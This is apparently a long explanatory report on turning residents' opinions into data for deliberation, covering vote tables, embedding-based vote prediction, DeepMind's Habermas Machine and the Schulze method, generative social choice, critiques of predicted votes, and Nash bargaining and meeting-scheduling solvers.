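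Choosing a list of statements can be treated as an election in which the statements are candidates for a committee. With *n* voters and *k* places, a group of at least *n*/*k* people who all agree with the same statement is large enough to claim a place. A list satisfies "justified representation" if at least one person in every such group agrees with something on the list. The guarantee is weak because the rest of the group may agree with nothing on the list. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the same condition to the top comments on online platforms.

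Grossi describes two ways to score a whole list of statements, or slate. Under harmonic scoring, each person adds 1 to the slate's score for the first statement they agree with, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Coverage counts the people who agree with at least one statement. To see the difference, suppose 120 residents fall into blocs of 72, 40 and 8, each of which agrees only with its own statements, and the town wants a slate of three.

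| Slate | Total agreements | Harmonic score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the bloc of 72 | **216** | 132 | 72 |
| Two from the bloc of 72, one from the bloc of 40 | 184 | **148** | 112 |
| One from each bloc | 120 | 120 | **120** |

Each rule selects a different slate. The bloc of 40 is a third of the 120 people, just large enough to qualify for one of the three places, and harmonic scoring gives it one. Coverage also gives a place to the bloc of eight, so the 72 get only one statement, the same number as the eight. A town would use harmonic scoring if it wanted the slate to mirror its population, and coverage if it wanted to hear as many different views as possible.

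All of these calculations depend on who agrees with what, but most cells in the vote table are blank. Halpern and colleagues report that people in the Uber conversation voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 statements, or about 5%. The share was probably higher among the statements that moderators kept.

Missing votes can hide the information needed to choose a fair slate. Suppose half of the residents agree only with statement 1, the other half agree only with statements 2 and 3, and the slate has two places. All three statements have 50% support. A slate of 2 and 3 would leave half of the residents without a statement they agree with, but the organisers can't tell this from the totals. They need people who have voted on at least two of the three statements, and with hundreds of statements, few people will have done so by chance.

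Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance which statements to ask about, the number of questions it needs can grow at least as fast as *m*¹¹, where *m* is the number of statements. They propose an adaptive method that shows new participants the statements that look promising based on earlier votes. For a slate of fixed size, the number of questions needed would grow only in proportion to *m* if each question could reveal the whole population's views on a few statements. In practice, each question reveals one person's views, and their bound then grows with the sixth power of the slate's size, which is 15,625 for a slate of five. The proof alone therefore gives little assurance that the method would work in a town of ordinary size, but in tests on data from Polis and Reddit it found roughly representative slates from far fewer votes. Its drawback is that the first voters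 influence which statements later voters see.

Grossi thinks the map and the groups should meet a fairness standard too. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups, so a person with unusual views can end up far from their group's centre. PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and minimising total error does not ensure that it represents minorities well. Fairer clustering methods exist, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of fairness a deliberation needs.

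### Filling blanks from text

Column averages are a crude way to fill blanks. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), a common alternative is to use the existing votes to place people and statements in a space with few dimensions, and infer the missing votes from their positions. The estimate for Lena's blank might then be close to Piotr's −1. But this method can't help with a statement that nobody has voted on, or a resident who has written a paragraph but cast no votes.

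An embedding model could help in both cases, because it needs only the text. The system would embed Dana's paragraph and each statement, and predict that she prefers the statements closest to her paragraph. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. (Some systems instead have a language model read a person's whole opinion and predict the vote, as "Leaving opinions as text and predicting votes from them" explains.)

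This works only if a person who endorses one text would also endorse the texts close to it. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe examine whether that is true. They distinguish semantic similarity, which includes shared topic and wording, from preferential similarity, where a person agrees more with a text the closer it is to what they wrote.

In one of their examples, a participant wants something to be legal and says that religion has no place in politics "if we truly want to be free". A second text repeats this almost word for word but says "illegal" and gives religion a place. A third says in different words that laws should stay secular for the sake of freedom. Under sentence-T5-XL, a standard embedding model, the second text has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while the third, which agrees with the original, has a similarity of only 0.82.

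To explain such errors, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe split the similarity in two. They assume that a few directions in the embedding carry a person's stance and values, and that the rest carry "nuisance" such as style and wording. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from all directions equally. If *a* is what a person wrote, *p* a statement they prefer and *n* one they like less, then

similarity(*a*, *p*) − similarity(*a*, *n*) = Δ_S + Δ_T

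where Δ_S is the difference that comes from stance and Δ_T the difference that comes from nuisance. The model ranks the statements correctly if the sum, called the margin, is above zero.

Take the two sentences "Lower the age, but only if schools teach civics" and "Don't lower the age, even if schools teach civics". Let the first be Dana's text and the second the one she likes less, and let the one she prefers be "Sixteen-year-olds could help choose the council after a course on how it works". These numbers are invented:

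| | From stance | From nuisance | Similarity to Dana's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement she prefers | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Statement she likes less | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.35 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

Stance favors the correct ranking, but the shared wording outweighs it. If nuisance similarity such as this counted half as much, the margin would be 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 and the ranking would be correct.

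Blair, Procaccia and Tambe tested how often this matters on 11 datasets from online deliberations and surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The topics included abortion, campus protests, Brexit and the minimum wage. They built triplets like the one above from each participant's text and votes, and counted how often a model ranked the preferred statement higher. Four widely used models did so for 57.8% to 65.2% of these natural triplets, averaged over the datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

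Embeddings contain some information about preferences. Among the statements they voted yes or no on, participants approved of the fifth closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. But people who share a stance often share vocabulary, so similar wording alone could explain the difference.

To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts into 875 "hard" triplets, in which the text with the same stance uses different words and the text with the opposite stance uses similar ones. Accuracy fell to between 6.3% and 48.3%. Blair and his co-authors conclude that the models' success on natural triplets came almost entirely from wording that correlates with preferences. Hard triplets are a worst case by design, and most statements in a real deliberation won't be near-copies with the meaning reversed. But participants do amend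 one another's proposals, and a system that helps a group draft an agreement needs to detect changes such as "only if" becoming "even if".

### Teaching embeddings about preferences

The researchers also used hard triplets to improve the embedding models. They generated opinions on political and social issues with Claude Sonnet 4, had GPT-4o turn them into 2,000 new hard triplets, and fine-tuned the models on a sample of these. Training lowers log(1 + *e*^(−margin)), which shrinks as the margin in favor of the preferred text grows. They prove that if nuisance favors the wrong text on average for any given stances, then any nuisance weight of at least 0 but less than 1 gives a lower expected loss than cosine's weight of 1. They stopped training early because a model trained on such triplets for too long would learn to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

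| Model | Natural triplets, before and after | Hard triplets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

None of the training texts came from the 11 datasets, so the gains on natural triplets are good evidence that the training carries over to real participants. The gains also seem to come from the conflict between stance and wording in the training triplets. When the researchers trained sentence-T5-XL on triplets where stance and wording agreed, it reached only 67.0% on natural triplets and 59.3% on hard ones.

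The gains on natural triplets are small, though. For the best model, tuning improved accuracy for 52% of participants and reduced it for 31%. GPT-4o classified 913 of the tuned model's errors and attributed 61% to surface similarity, so wording was still the main source of mistakes. It attributed another 20.5% to participants writing too little to show what they wanted. In one Polis conversation, 73% of the errors were of this kind. No embedding model could fix them, but the town could reduce them by asking people to write more than a sentence.

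Votes on the topic itself help more. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe left sentence-T5-XL as it was and used participants' votes to learn a projection, which reduces each embedding to 20 numbers chosen to predict preferences on that topic. A statement's predicted value to a person is then

*U* = −‖*L*ᵀψ(*a*) − *L*ᵀψ(*x*)‖²

where ψ(*a*) and ψ(*x*) are the embeddings of the person's text and the statement, and *L*ᵀ is the projection. The value is highest when the two projected points coincide. Accuracy rose to 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, although the projection had not trained on any hard triplets. In the legal/illegal example, the similarity of the reversed text fell to −0.74 and that of the text with the same stance rose to 0.99. The tuned model without votes had barely got this one right, at 0.79 and 0.81.

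Even a projection to a single number reached 70.1% on natural triplets, higher than the tuned model. About 50 triplets with known preferences were enough to match that model. One person who agrees with five statements and disagrees with ten provides 50 such triplets, though triplets from many people are probably more useful. So a simple projection can recover preferences that plain cosine similarity obscures in a standard embedding. Combining the two methods gave 78.0% on natural triplets and 87.4% on hard ones.

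This suggests that a town should collect some votes first and use text to extend them, because text alone is much less reliable. Even then, the best method gets more than one comparison in five wrong. It also only ranks statements, so somebody has to choose a cut-off between agree and disagree before it can fill a cell with a vote. The tests compare only ways of using text, so they don't show whether text predicts a missing vote better than the votes of similar participants would. Four of the five Polis datasets had fewer than 20 participants each.

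The researchers say such embeddings should not be the basis for binding decisions. They suggest using them to find missing viewpoints or to form discussion groups with a range of opinions. Mistakes in these uses do much less harm, and neither use requires claiming that Dana voted for something she never saw.

### What a vote table cannot hold

Even a table with no blanks wouldn't show how strongly people feel, because every agreement counts as +1. A resident who mildly prefers 18 and a sixteen-year-old's mother who has campaigned on the issue for years have equal and opposite entries. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them, and acknowledged that Polis is not well suited to setting priorities. Text may help a little. In two surveys about abortion where people rated statements from 0 to 6, the similarities from the projected embeddings had rank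 correlations of 0.63 and 0.72 with the ratings, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for the standard model. In a survey about chatbots, the correlation was only 0.33.

A pass is also ambiguous. The button on Polis reads "Pass / Unsure". Dana passed on "Lower the voting age to 16" because her answer depends on the schools, but someone else might pass because they have never thought about the question. Polis records both as 0, halfway between agreeing and disagreeing.

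Polis treats a statement with a condition as a separate column and doesn't record that it is a restricted version of another statement, which makes some votes hard to interpret. Ruth might disagree with lowering the age "once the schools teach civics" because she doesn't want to wait for the schools, but her −1 would look the same as Piotr's. Separate votes on three measures also don't show how anyone would rank the eight possible packages the town could choose by adopting or rejecting each one.

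Reasons are missing too, unless a statement includes them. Grossi notes that the text people contribute can explain why they hold their views, but that no robust method exists for extracting arguments from it, though language models are opening up new approaches. How much decisions suffer without reasons has to be tested by experiment (see "What is lost when text becomes data"), but an example shows how they could. Suppose Dana agrees with the civics statement, as Piotr did. She wants the class because she thinks it would prepare sixteen-year-olds to vote, and he wants it because he thinks pupils should learn about government long before they are old enough to vote. If a trial in two schools found that the class taught sixteen-year-olds nothing about the council, Dana might well turn against lowering the voting age, while Piotr would oppose it as before. Nobody could predict this difference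 from their identical votes on the class.

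## Leaving opinions as text and predicting votes from them

Storing Dana's paragraph as she wrote it keeps her condition and her reasons. But a system still has to choose between possible agreements, and it can't count paragraphs the way it counts votes. One solution is to have a language model read each person's text and predict how that person would vote. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, works this way. They tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

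### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements from all the opinions. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on group statements that earlier participants rated highly.

A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts what each participant would think of each draft. It takes in a person's opinion and a draft, and outputs a number, or reward, that is higher the more the person should agree. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke into pairs and fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. This turns a difference in reward into a probability:

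P(Dana prefers *x* to *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Suppose a draft that lowers the voting age once schools teach civics has a reward of 1.2 for Dana, and a draft that keeps it at 18 has a reward of 0.1. The model then predicts a 75% chance that she prefers the first. The Habermas Machine uses only the order of the rewards, so a 51% chance and a 99% chance produce the same ranking of the two drafts.

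An aggregation rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times and shows the winners to the participants, who rate and rank them. These are the first real votes, and the same rule combines them.

Each participant then writes a critique of the winning statement. Dana might write that it should cover what happens if the schools can't offer the class. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. It then holds more simulated elections and returns the results for participants to rank again. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

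### The Schulze method

The aggregation rule is the Schulze method, named after Markus Schulze. Suppose there are three drafts: "Now" lowers the voting age to 16 at once, "Class" lowers it once the schools teach civics, and "Keep" leaves it at 18. The reward model predicts these rankings for three residents:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Now | Class | Keep |
| Dana | Class | Keep | Now |
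| Piotr | Keep | Class | Now |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts in pairs. Dana and Piotr prefer Class to Now, and Dana and Omar prefer Class to Keep, so Class wins both comparisons 2–1. Under this method, a draft that beats every other draft always wins, so the result is Class.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Suppose Piotr thinks the class would waste money and would rather lower the age without it. With his new ranking, Now beats Class 2–1, Class beats Keep 2–1, and Keep beats Now 2–1. The method resolves such cycles by comparing paths. A path from X to Y is a chain of drafts in which each one beats the next, and its strength is the number of votes for the winning draft in its narrowest win. X defeats Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path back. The winner is the draft that no other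 defeats.

With three residents, every path in this cycle has a strength of 2, so the result is a tie. A larger group can break the tie. Suppose there are seven residents: three share Omar's ranking, two share Dana's and two share Piotr's new one.

| Pair | Direct vote | Strongest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Now and Class | Now wins 5–2 | Now to Class: 5. Class to Keep to Now: 4 |
| Class and Keep | Class wins 5–2 | Class to Keep: 5. Keep to Now to Class: 4 |
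| Keep and Now | Keep wins 4–3 | Keep to Now: 4. Now to Class to Keep: 5 |

Now wins, because the method in effect overrides the narrowest result in the cycle.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that near-identical drafts couldn't distort, which matters when one model writes all 16 drafts. Suppose four of seven residents prefer Class to Keep, but the model has drafted Class in two wordings and the four split evenly between them. If only first choices counted, Keep would win with three votes to two for each Class draft. Under the Schulze method, each Class draft still beats Keep 4–3.

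The method can't correct a wrong prediction, although some wrong predictions don't change the winner. In the first table, if the reward model misses Dana's "only if" and predicts that she would rank Now second and Keep third, Class still wins. If the model also predicts that she would rank Now ahead of Class, then Now, which is actually her last choice, wins the simulated election by beating both other drafts 2–1.

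### Rankings or scores

Since the reward model outputs numbers, the system could add them up. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine combined predicted scores in several ways, from counting everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that combining scores is computationally simpler, but it relies on the questionable assumption that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's. It may also reward people who exaggerate.

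Here are scores from 0 to 10 that fit the rankings in the first table.

| | Now | Class | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Dana | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Piotr | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | **17** |
| Lowest score | 0 | **3** | 2 |

Keep has the highest total, although two of the three residents prefer Class. If Piotr had given Keep a 7 instead of a 10, Class would have won 15–14. We can't tell from the scores whether he cares about this much more than the others do, uses the ends of the scale more freely, or guessed that a 10 would help his side.

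Rankings avoid the problem by leaving out how strong each preference is. If Piotr really does care far more than Omar and Dana, a ranking can't reflect that. Rankings also discard the reward model's uncertainty. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could instead consider a range of possible preferences for each person, weighted by its confidence in each, since it may predict some people's preferences much less accurately than others'.

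### What the *Science* study found

The study had 5,734 participants, all adults in the UK, but many of them supplied training data. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine's margin over amateurs is modest, and this comparison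 did not include a critique round. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. In three other cohorts, totalling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the critiques. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

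Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. It rose by about eight points on average in the three cohorts, and the proportion of unanimous groups in one cohort rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change, so exposure to other views probably doesn't explain the effect.

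Some of this convergence was towards the majority. Where groups disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The statements did not seem to neglect minorities, who made up 29% of these groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights are rough because the researchers estimated them from sentence-T5 embeddings, and positions estimated from the embeddings explained only 41% of the variation in participants' ratings of their own positions. Ordinary summaries may treat minority views less well, as "What is lost when text becomes data" discusses.

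Finally, a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status discussed nine questions over three weeks. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

The study also included ablation tests, which remove or replace parts of a system to see how much each contributes. According to Tessler and colleagues (2026), the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. Choosing well among the drafts, the step that turns text into structured data, was therefore more important than drafting fluently.

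Training on real votes also helped. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, yet it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the researchers had prompted but not fine-tuned. They attribute this to the reward model's fine-tuning on people's preferences for this specific task. Newer models have long since overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a prompted model might outperform the reward model today. But a newer model could also be fine-tuned on the same data, and the researchers expected that to work even better.

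Since then, a team that includes Bakker has applied a similar approach to the fact-checking notes that X users write on one another's posts, and Tessler and colleagues call the early evidence promising. Their 2026 paper discusses the design but reports no new experiment. They warn that in much larger groups, a system that maximises endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, with each table agreeing on a statement. The system would then look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one person at each table might disappear in the first round, even though 100 residents share it.

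### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine is designed to find one statement that a whole group can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses predicted votes to write a slate of statements that represents a divided group proportionally. Unlike the slates in the previous section, this one can include statements that no participant submitted.

The method uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, the model is given a group of people and a number *r*, and tries to write a statement that the *r*-th most supportive person in the group would rate as highly as possible. The statement has to be acceptable to everyone if *r* is the size of the group, but only has to please one person if *r* is 1.

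To fill *k* places for *n* people, the process sets *r* to *n*/*k* and asks for a statement. It matches the statement to the *n*/*k* people with the highest predicted ratings, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone who is left. Suppose six residents need a slate of two, so *r* is 3. To keep the example small, the model can choose only from the three drafts above, and it predicts these ratings from 0 to 6:

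| | Now | Class | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ruth | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Dana | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Piotr | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Lena | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Tom | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Third-highest rating among all six | 2 | 4 | **5** |
| Third-highest among Omar, Ruth and Dana | 2 | **4** | 0 |

The first round picks Keep and matches it to Piotr, Lena and Tom. The second picks Class for the other three. Omar and Ruth would both prefer Now, but they are only a third of the residents, which is too few to decide half of the slate.

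Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies "balanced justified representation". This means the process can match people to statements in equal shares without ignoring any group of at least *n*/*k* people. A group is ignored if all its members would rate the same statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their own matched statements below that level. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write on the topic, whereas the version in the previous section covered only statements participants had submitted.

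The process uses ratings, so it still partly has the problem with scores. It never adds the ratings up, and stretching everyone's scale in the same way wouldn't change the result. But it does compare Dana's 6 with Ruth's 4 when deciding whom to match, so it relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by a given rating. That is more plausible if each number has a label, such as "excellently" for 5.

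A generative query has to include text from everyone in the group, which is difficult in practice. If each query can cover only slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people, no process can guarantee representation in every case. With 1,000 residents and a slate of five, 160 people per query would not be enough. The proof relies on contrived preferences. If real preferences have some structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of people's preferences but not on the number of residents.

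Models also make mistakes, so Fish and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o answers discriminative queries. In August 2024, for a later version of the paper, they asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and rate five example statements on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was given a person's answers and four of the ratings, and predicted the fifth. Its average error was 0.93 points. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The best embeddings in the previous section were right 78% of the time on a similar task, but GPT-4o had much more information about each person. Participants typically spent 26 minutes on the survey, and some wrote more than 1,000 words.

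Generative queries were harder because GPT-4o, though it wrote good statements for a given group, had trouble working out which people could agree with one another. Fish and colleagues therefore had it rate everyone on 50 features drawn from the responses, used a clustering algorithm to form groups, and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They then used discriminative queries to pick the best statement, so predicted votes decide among the language model's drafts, as in the Habermas Machine.

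The researchers tested the resulting slate of five statements on a new sample of 100 residents, who rated how well each statement captured their view. They then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the original texts and asked it for five statements.

| | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
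| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest ignored group, judged by the statements on the other slate (20 would break the guarantee) | 5 | 9 |

The full process did better on every measure, but the gaps are small for a sample of 100. GPT-4o's training data probably included a lot of text about abortion, so the model may have needed little help to list the main positions. A town's dispute over its own council would be a harder test. The survey also doesn't show whether the people who wrote the original texts felt represented, because they never saw the slate.

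*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up, extends the guarantee to imperfect answers. When the model makes larger errors, the guarantee protects only larger groups whose members are served worse by their statements. The paper also limits a slate by its total word count, so a town could ask for 100 words and leave their division to the process. The system beat four simpler methods on four datasets of drug reviews and Polis comments. Nobody could ask the drug reviewers what they thought of the slates, so their satisfaction was presumably also a prediction.

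### Predicted votes and real ones

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. One reason is that the losing side needs grounds to accept the result. Anyone can follow a majority vote and see whether they lost. Lazar and Manuali object, as Grossi does, that nobody can reliably reproduce how a language model arrives at its answer. People who dislike a model's consensus statement also can't rule out that the model was biased, or that someone planted instructions to the model in the opinion they submitted.

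This criticism applies more to the predictions than to the counting. Anyone with the predicted rankings could rerun the Schulze method and check the winner. But Dana couldn't find out why the reward model put Now first in her ranking, and that ranking would count as her vote even though she never cast it.

Other parts of Lazar and Manuali's argument would hold even if every prediction were correct. Voting gives people control over those who exercise power on their behalf. Lazar and Manuali also think taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and a proxy can't take part for someone else. They object that systems like the one Fish and colleagues built treat preferences as fixed after an initial survey. They accept that several rounds could partly solve this, and the Habermas Machine has two. But its participants never meet, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that people are much more willing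 to compromise face to face. These arguments imply that even an accurately predicted preference lacks the authority of an expressed one.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) cite Lazar and Manuali on whether the predictions are accurate, and make proposals that partly answer the wider objection. They suggest showing participants the predictions during the deliberation and letting them correct any that are wrong. The system could also ask participants questions when their preferences are unclear. Its statements would remain proposals that participants can criticise, approve or reject, and would not become binding policy on their own.

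If Dana sees that the system has ranked Now first for her and moves it to last, that ranking becomes her own. If she changes nothing, it is less clear what she has endorsed. She would have to read about 2,000 words to check her predicted ranking of 16 drafts properly, and people may accept a ranking because it is already there, as seems to happen with Consult's labels. Tessler and colleagues note that models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These people may also find it harder to check a long list, so they may be the least likely to correct the errors in their rankings.

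A real vote at the end protects Dana from a bad statement, but it includes only the drafts that win simulated elections. If a wrong prediction eliminates Class, she can vote against Now but not for Class. She can still ask for Class in her critique, which makes the second round an important safeguard as well as a way to improve the wording.

Fish and colleagues propose a stronger check for high-stakes decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the town would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate left out. Otherwise, the town could run the process again or choose a representative slate from the statements people had voted on. The result would be no worse than that of an ordinary vote, even if the model's answers were useless. But the check needs many real votes. A town that asked each resident about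 only a few statements would again have a table full of blanks, and might miss a group that the slate left out.

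## Searching for an agreement with structured preferences

The Habermas Machine can only offer residents statements that a language model has drafted. If a system has each person's scores for the separate parts of an agreement, a program can compare every combination of those parts, including ones nobody has suggested. Searching for a good agreement this way is a form of planning. So is choosing the next question to ask, which requires the system to record how sure it is of the scores.

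### Adding up scores

Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, have to agree on the opening hours and fees of the town's swimming pool. Ana swims before work. Ben coaches in the evenings and wants higher fees to pay for repairs. Each has 100 points to divide among the things they want.

| | Early hours | Late hours | Low fees | High fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

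The simplest utility function adds up a person's scores, one for each issue. If a deal *d* selects option *o*ₘ on issue *m*, and *s*ₘ(*o*ₘ) is the person's score for that option, then

*U*(*d*) = Σ *s*ₘ(*o*ₘ)

Early hours with high fees are therefore worth 80 + 0 = 80 to Ana and 0 + 70 = 70 to Ben.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function in a simulated negotiation about building a sports facility. Six parties have to agree on five issues, whose options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party needs scores only for the individual options, and a program can use them to calculate that party's utility for all 720 deals.

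A search also needs each person's fallback, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is what they get if there is no deal. In the simulation, a deal is acceptable to a party only if it is worth more than that party's fallback. Of the 720 deals, 21 meet this condition for at least five parties, including two with a veto, and only three meet it for all six.

Careful negotiators also work out scores and fallbacks in advance. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports on a competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. The winning agent's creator had told it to evaluate the importance of each issue and set walkaway thresholds before it started. This was only one agent, so its victory is weak evidence that the preparation helped.

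Adding up scores assumes that the value of an option on one issue doesn't depend on what is chosen on the others. Dana's view breaks this assumption. In the first section's numbers, lowering the voting age is worth 7 to her with a civics class and −2 without one, so the class adds 9 points. An additive function would have to add the same 9 points if the voting age stayed at 18. Since keeping it at 18 is worth 0 without the class, it would be worth 9 with the class. The program would treat this as Dana's favourite package, although nothing she wrote suggests that it is.

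The town could fix this by treating the voting age and the class as one issue with four options. But combining issues quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 options.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for choosing among deals that leave nobody worse off than their fallback. It picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. For two people with fallbacks *f*₁ and *f*₂, it maximises

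(*U*₁(*d*) − *f*₁) × (*U*₂(*d*) − *f*₂)

Ana and Ben both get 0 without a deal, so their gains equal their utilities.

| Deal | Ana | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hours, low fees | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Early hours, high fees | 80 | 70 | **5,600** |
| Late hours, low fees | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Late hours, high fees | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The rule picks early hours with high fees. Each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, and both get most of what they want.

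A program that maximised the total score would pick the same deal here. But suppose Ana had scored her options out of 1,000, giving them 800 and 200. Early hours with low fees would then have the highest total, 1,000, and Ben would get nothing. The Nash solution would stay the same, because multiplying all of Ana's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten. It therefore avoids the objection that different people's scores shouldn't be added up because they may not share a scale. People could still misstate which issue matters more to them (see "What structuring costs participants and organisers").

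Computer scientists have used Nash's model for decades. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation*, published in 1996, draws on it to design rules for negotiation between computers. It acknowledges that the idealised player in such models reflects human behaviour imperfectly, though it is "quite appropriate for computers". Deliberation involves people, however, and Ben might turn down a deal worth 70 points if he thinks Ana has treated him badly.

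### When a score is wrong

Suppose a model extracts the scores from a conversation but swaps Ana's two numbers, recording 20 for early hours and 80 for low fees.

| Deal | Product with the swapped scores | What Ana and Ben really get |
|---|---|---|
| Early hours, high fees | 20 × 70 = 1,400 | 80 and 70 |
| Late hours, low fees | 80 × 30 = **2,400** | 20 and 30 |

The search now picks late hours with low fees. Compared with the best deal, Ana loses 60 points and Ben loses 40, even though his record is correct. Running the search again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the calculation is right for the recorded numbers. Ana might well notice the mistake if the system told her in plain words that it had given up early hours to get her low fees.

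Small errors in the recorded scores often don't change the deal. If Ana's points still add up to 100, the search finds the right deal as long as her recorded score for early hours is above 30, so even recording 50 instead of 80 wouldn't change the outcome. But a small error can matter when her real score is close to 30. If it were 35, recording it as 29 would change the deal.

### Joining a language model to a solver

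Few people will fill in a table of points, so some systems have a language model translate ordinary sentences into a form that a search program can use. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, did this for scheduling meetings. Their system, MeetMate, uses constraint programming, in which a program looks for the solution that best satisfies a list of conditions. The organiser of a meeting chats with a language model, which writes each preference as a short Python function. The function returns 1 if a possible time satisfies the preference and 0 if it doesn't. MeetMate then suggests the time *t* with the highest value of

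Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*t*)

where *f*ᵢ is the function for preference *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

Each function can depend on the whole proposal, so this format could represent Dana's condition. A function could return 0 for any package that lowers the voting age without a civics class, and 1 for all others.

The model keeps the preferences in order of importance, so users don't enter the weights. The order depends partly on wording, with "need" ranking above "if possible". Each preference outweighs all the lower ones combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, a time that satisfies only the first preference beats one that satisfies both of the others, 4 to 3. This works for a requirement such as "Anton has to be there", but not for someone who would give up their first choice for enough smaller gains.

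MeetMate scores every possible meeting time, since there are so few. Lawless and colleagues report that checking 100,000 times against 10,000 preferences would take under ten seconds. Finding out what people want and translating it correctly are harder than this search, and Lawless and colleagues examined these problems in three studies.

In the first, a diary study, 64 employees of a large technology company recorded for a week how they scheduled 114 meetings and what they thought of the times that an existing calendar tool suggested. Just over half of the 211 preferences they expressed were about the day or time of day, but others depended on facts that weren't in their work calendars, such as when they had to pick up a child. A form with fixed fields would have missed many of these preferences. In 57% of cases, the first request left out how long the meeting should be.

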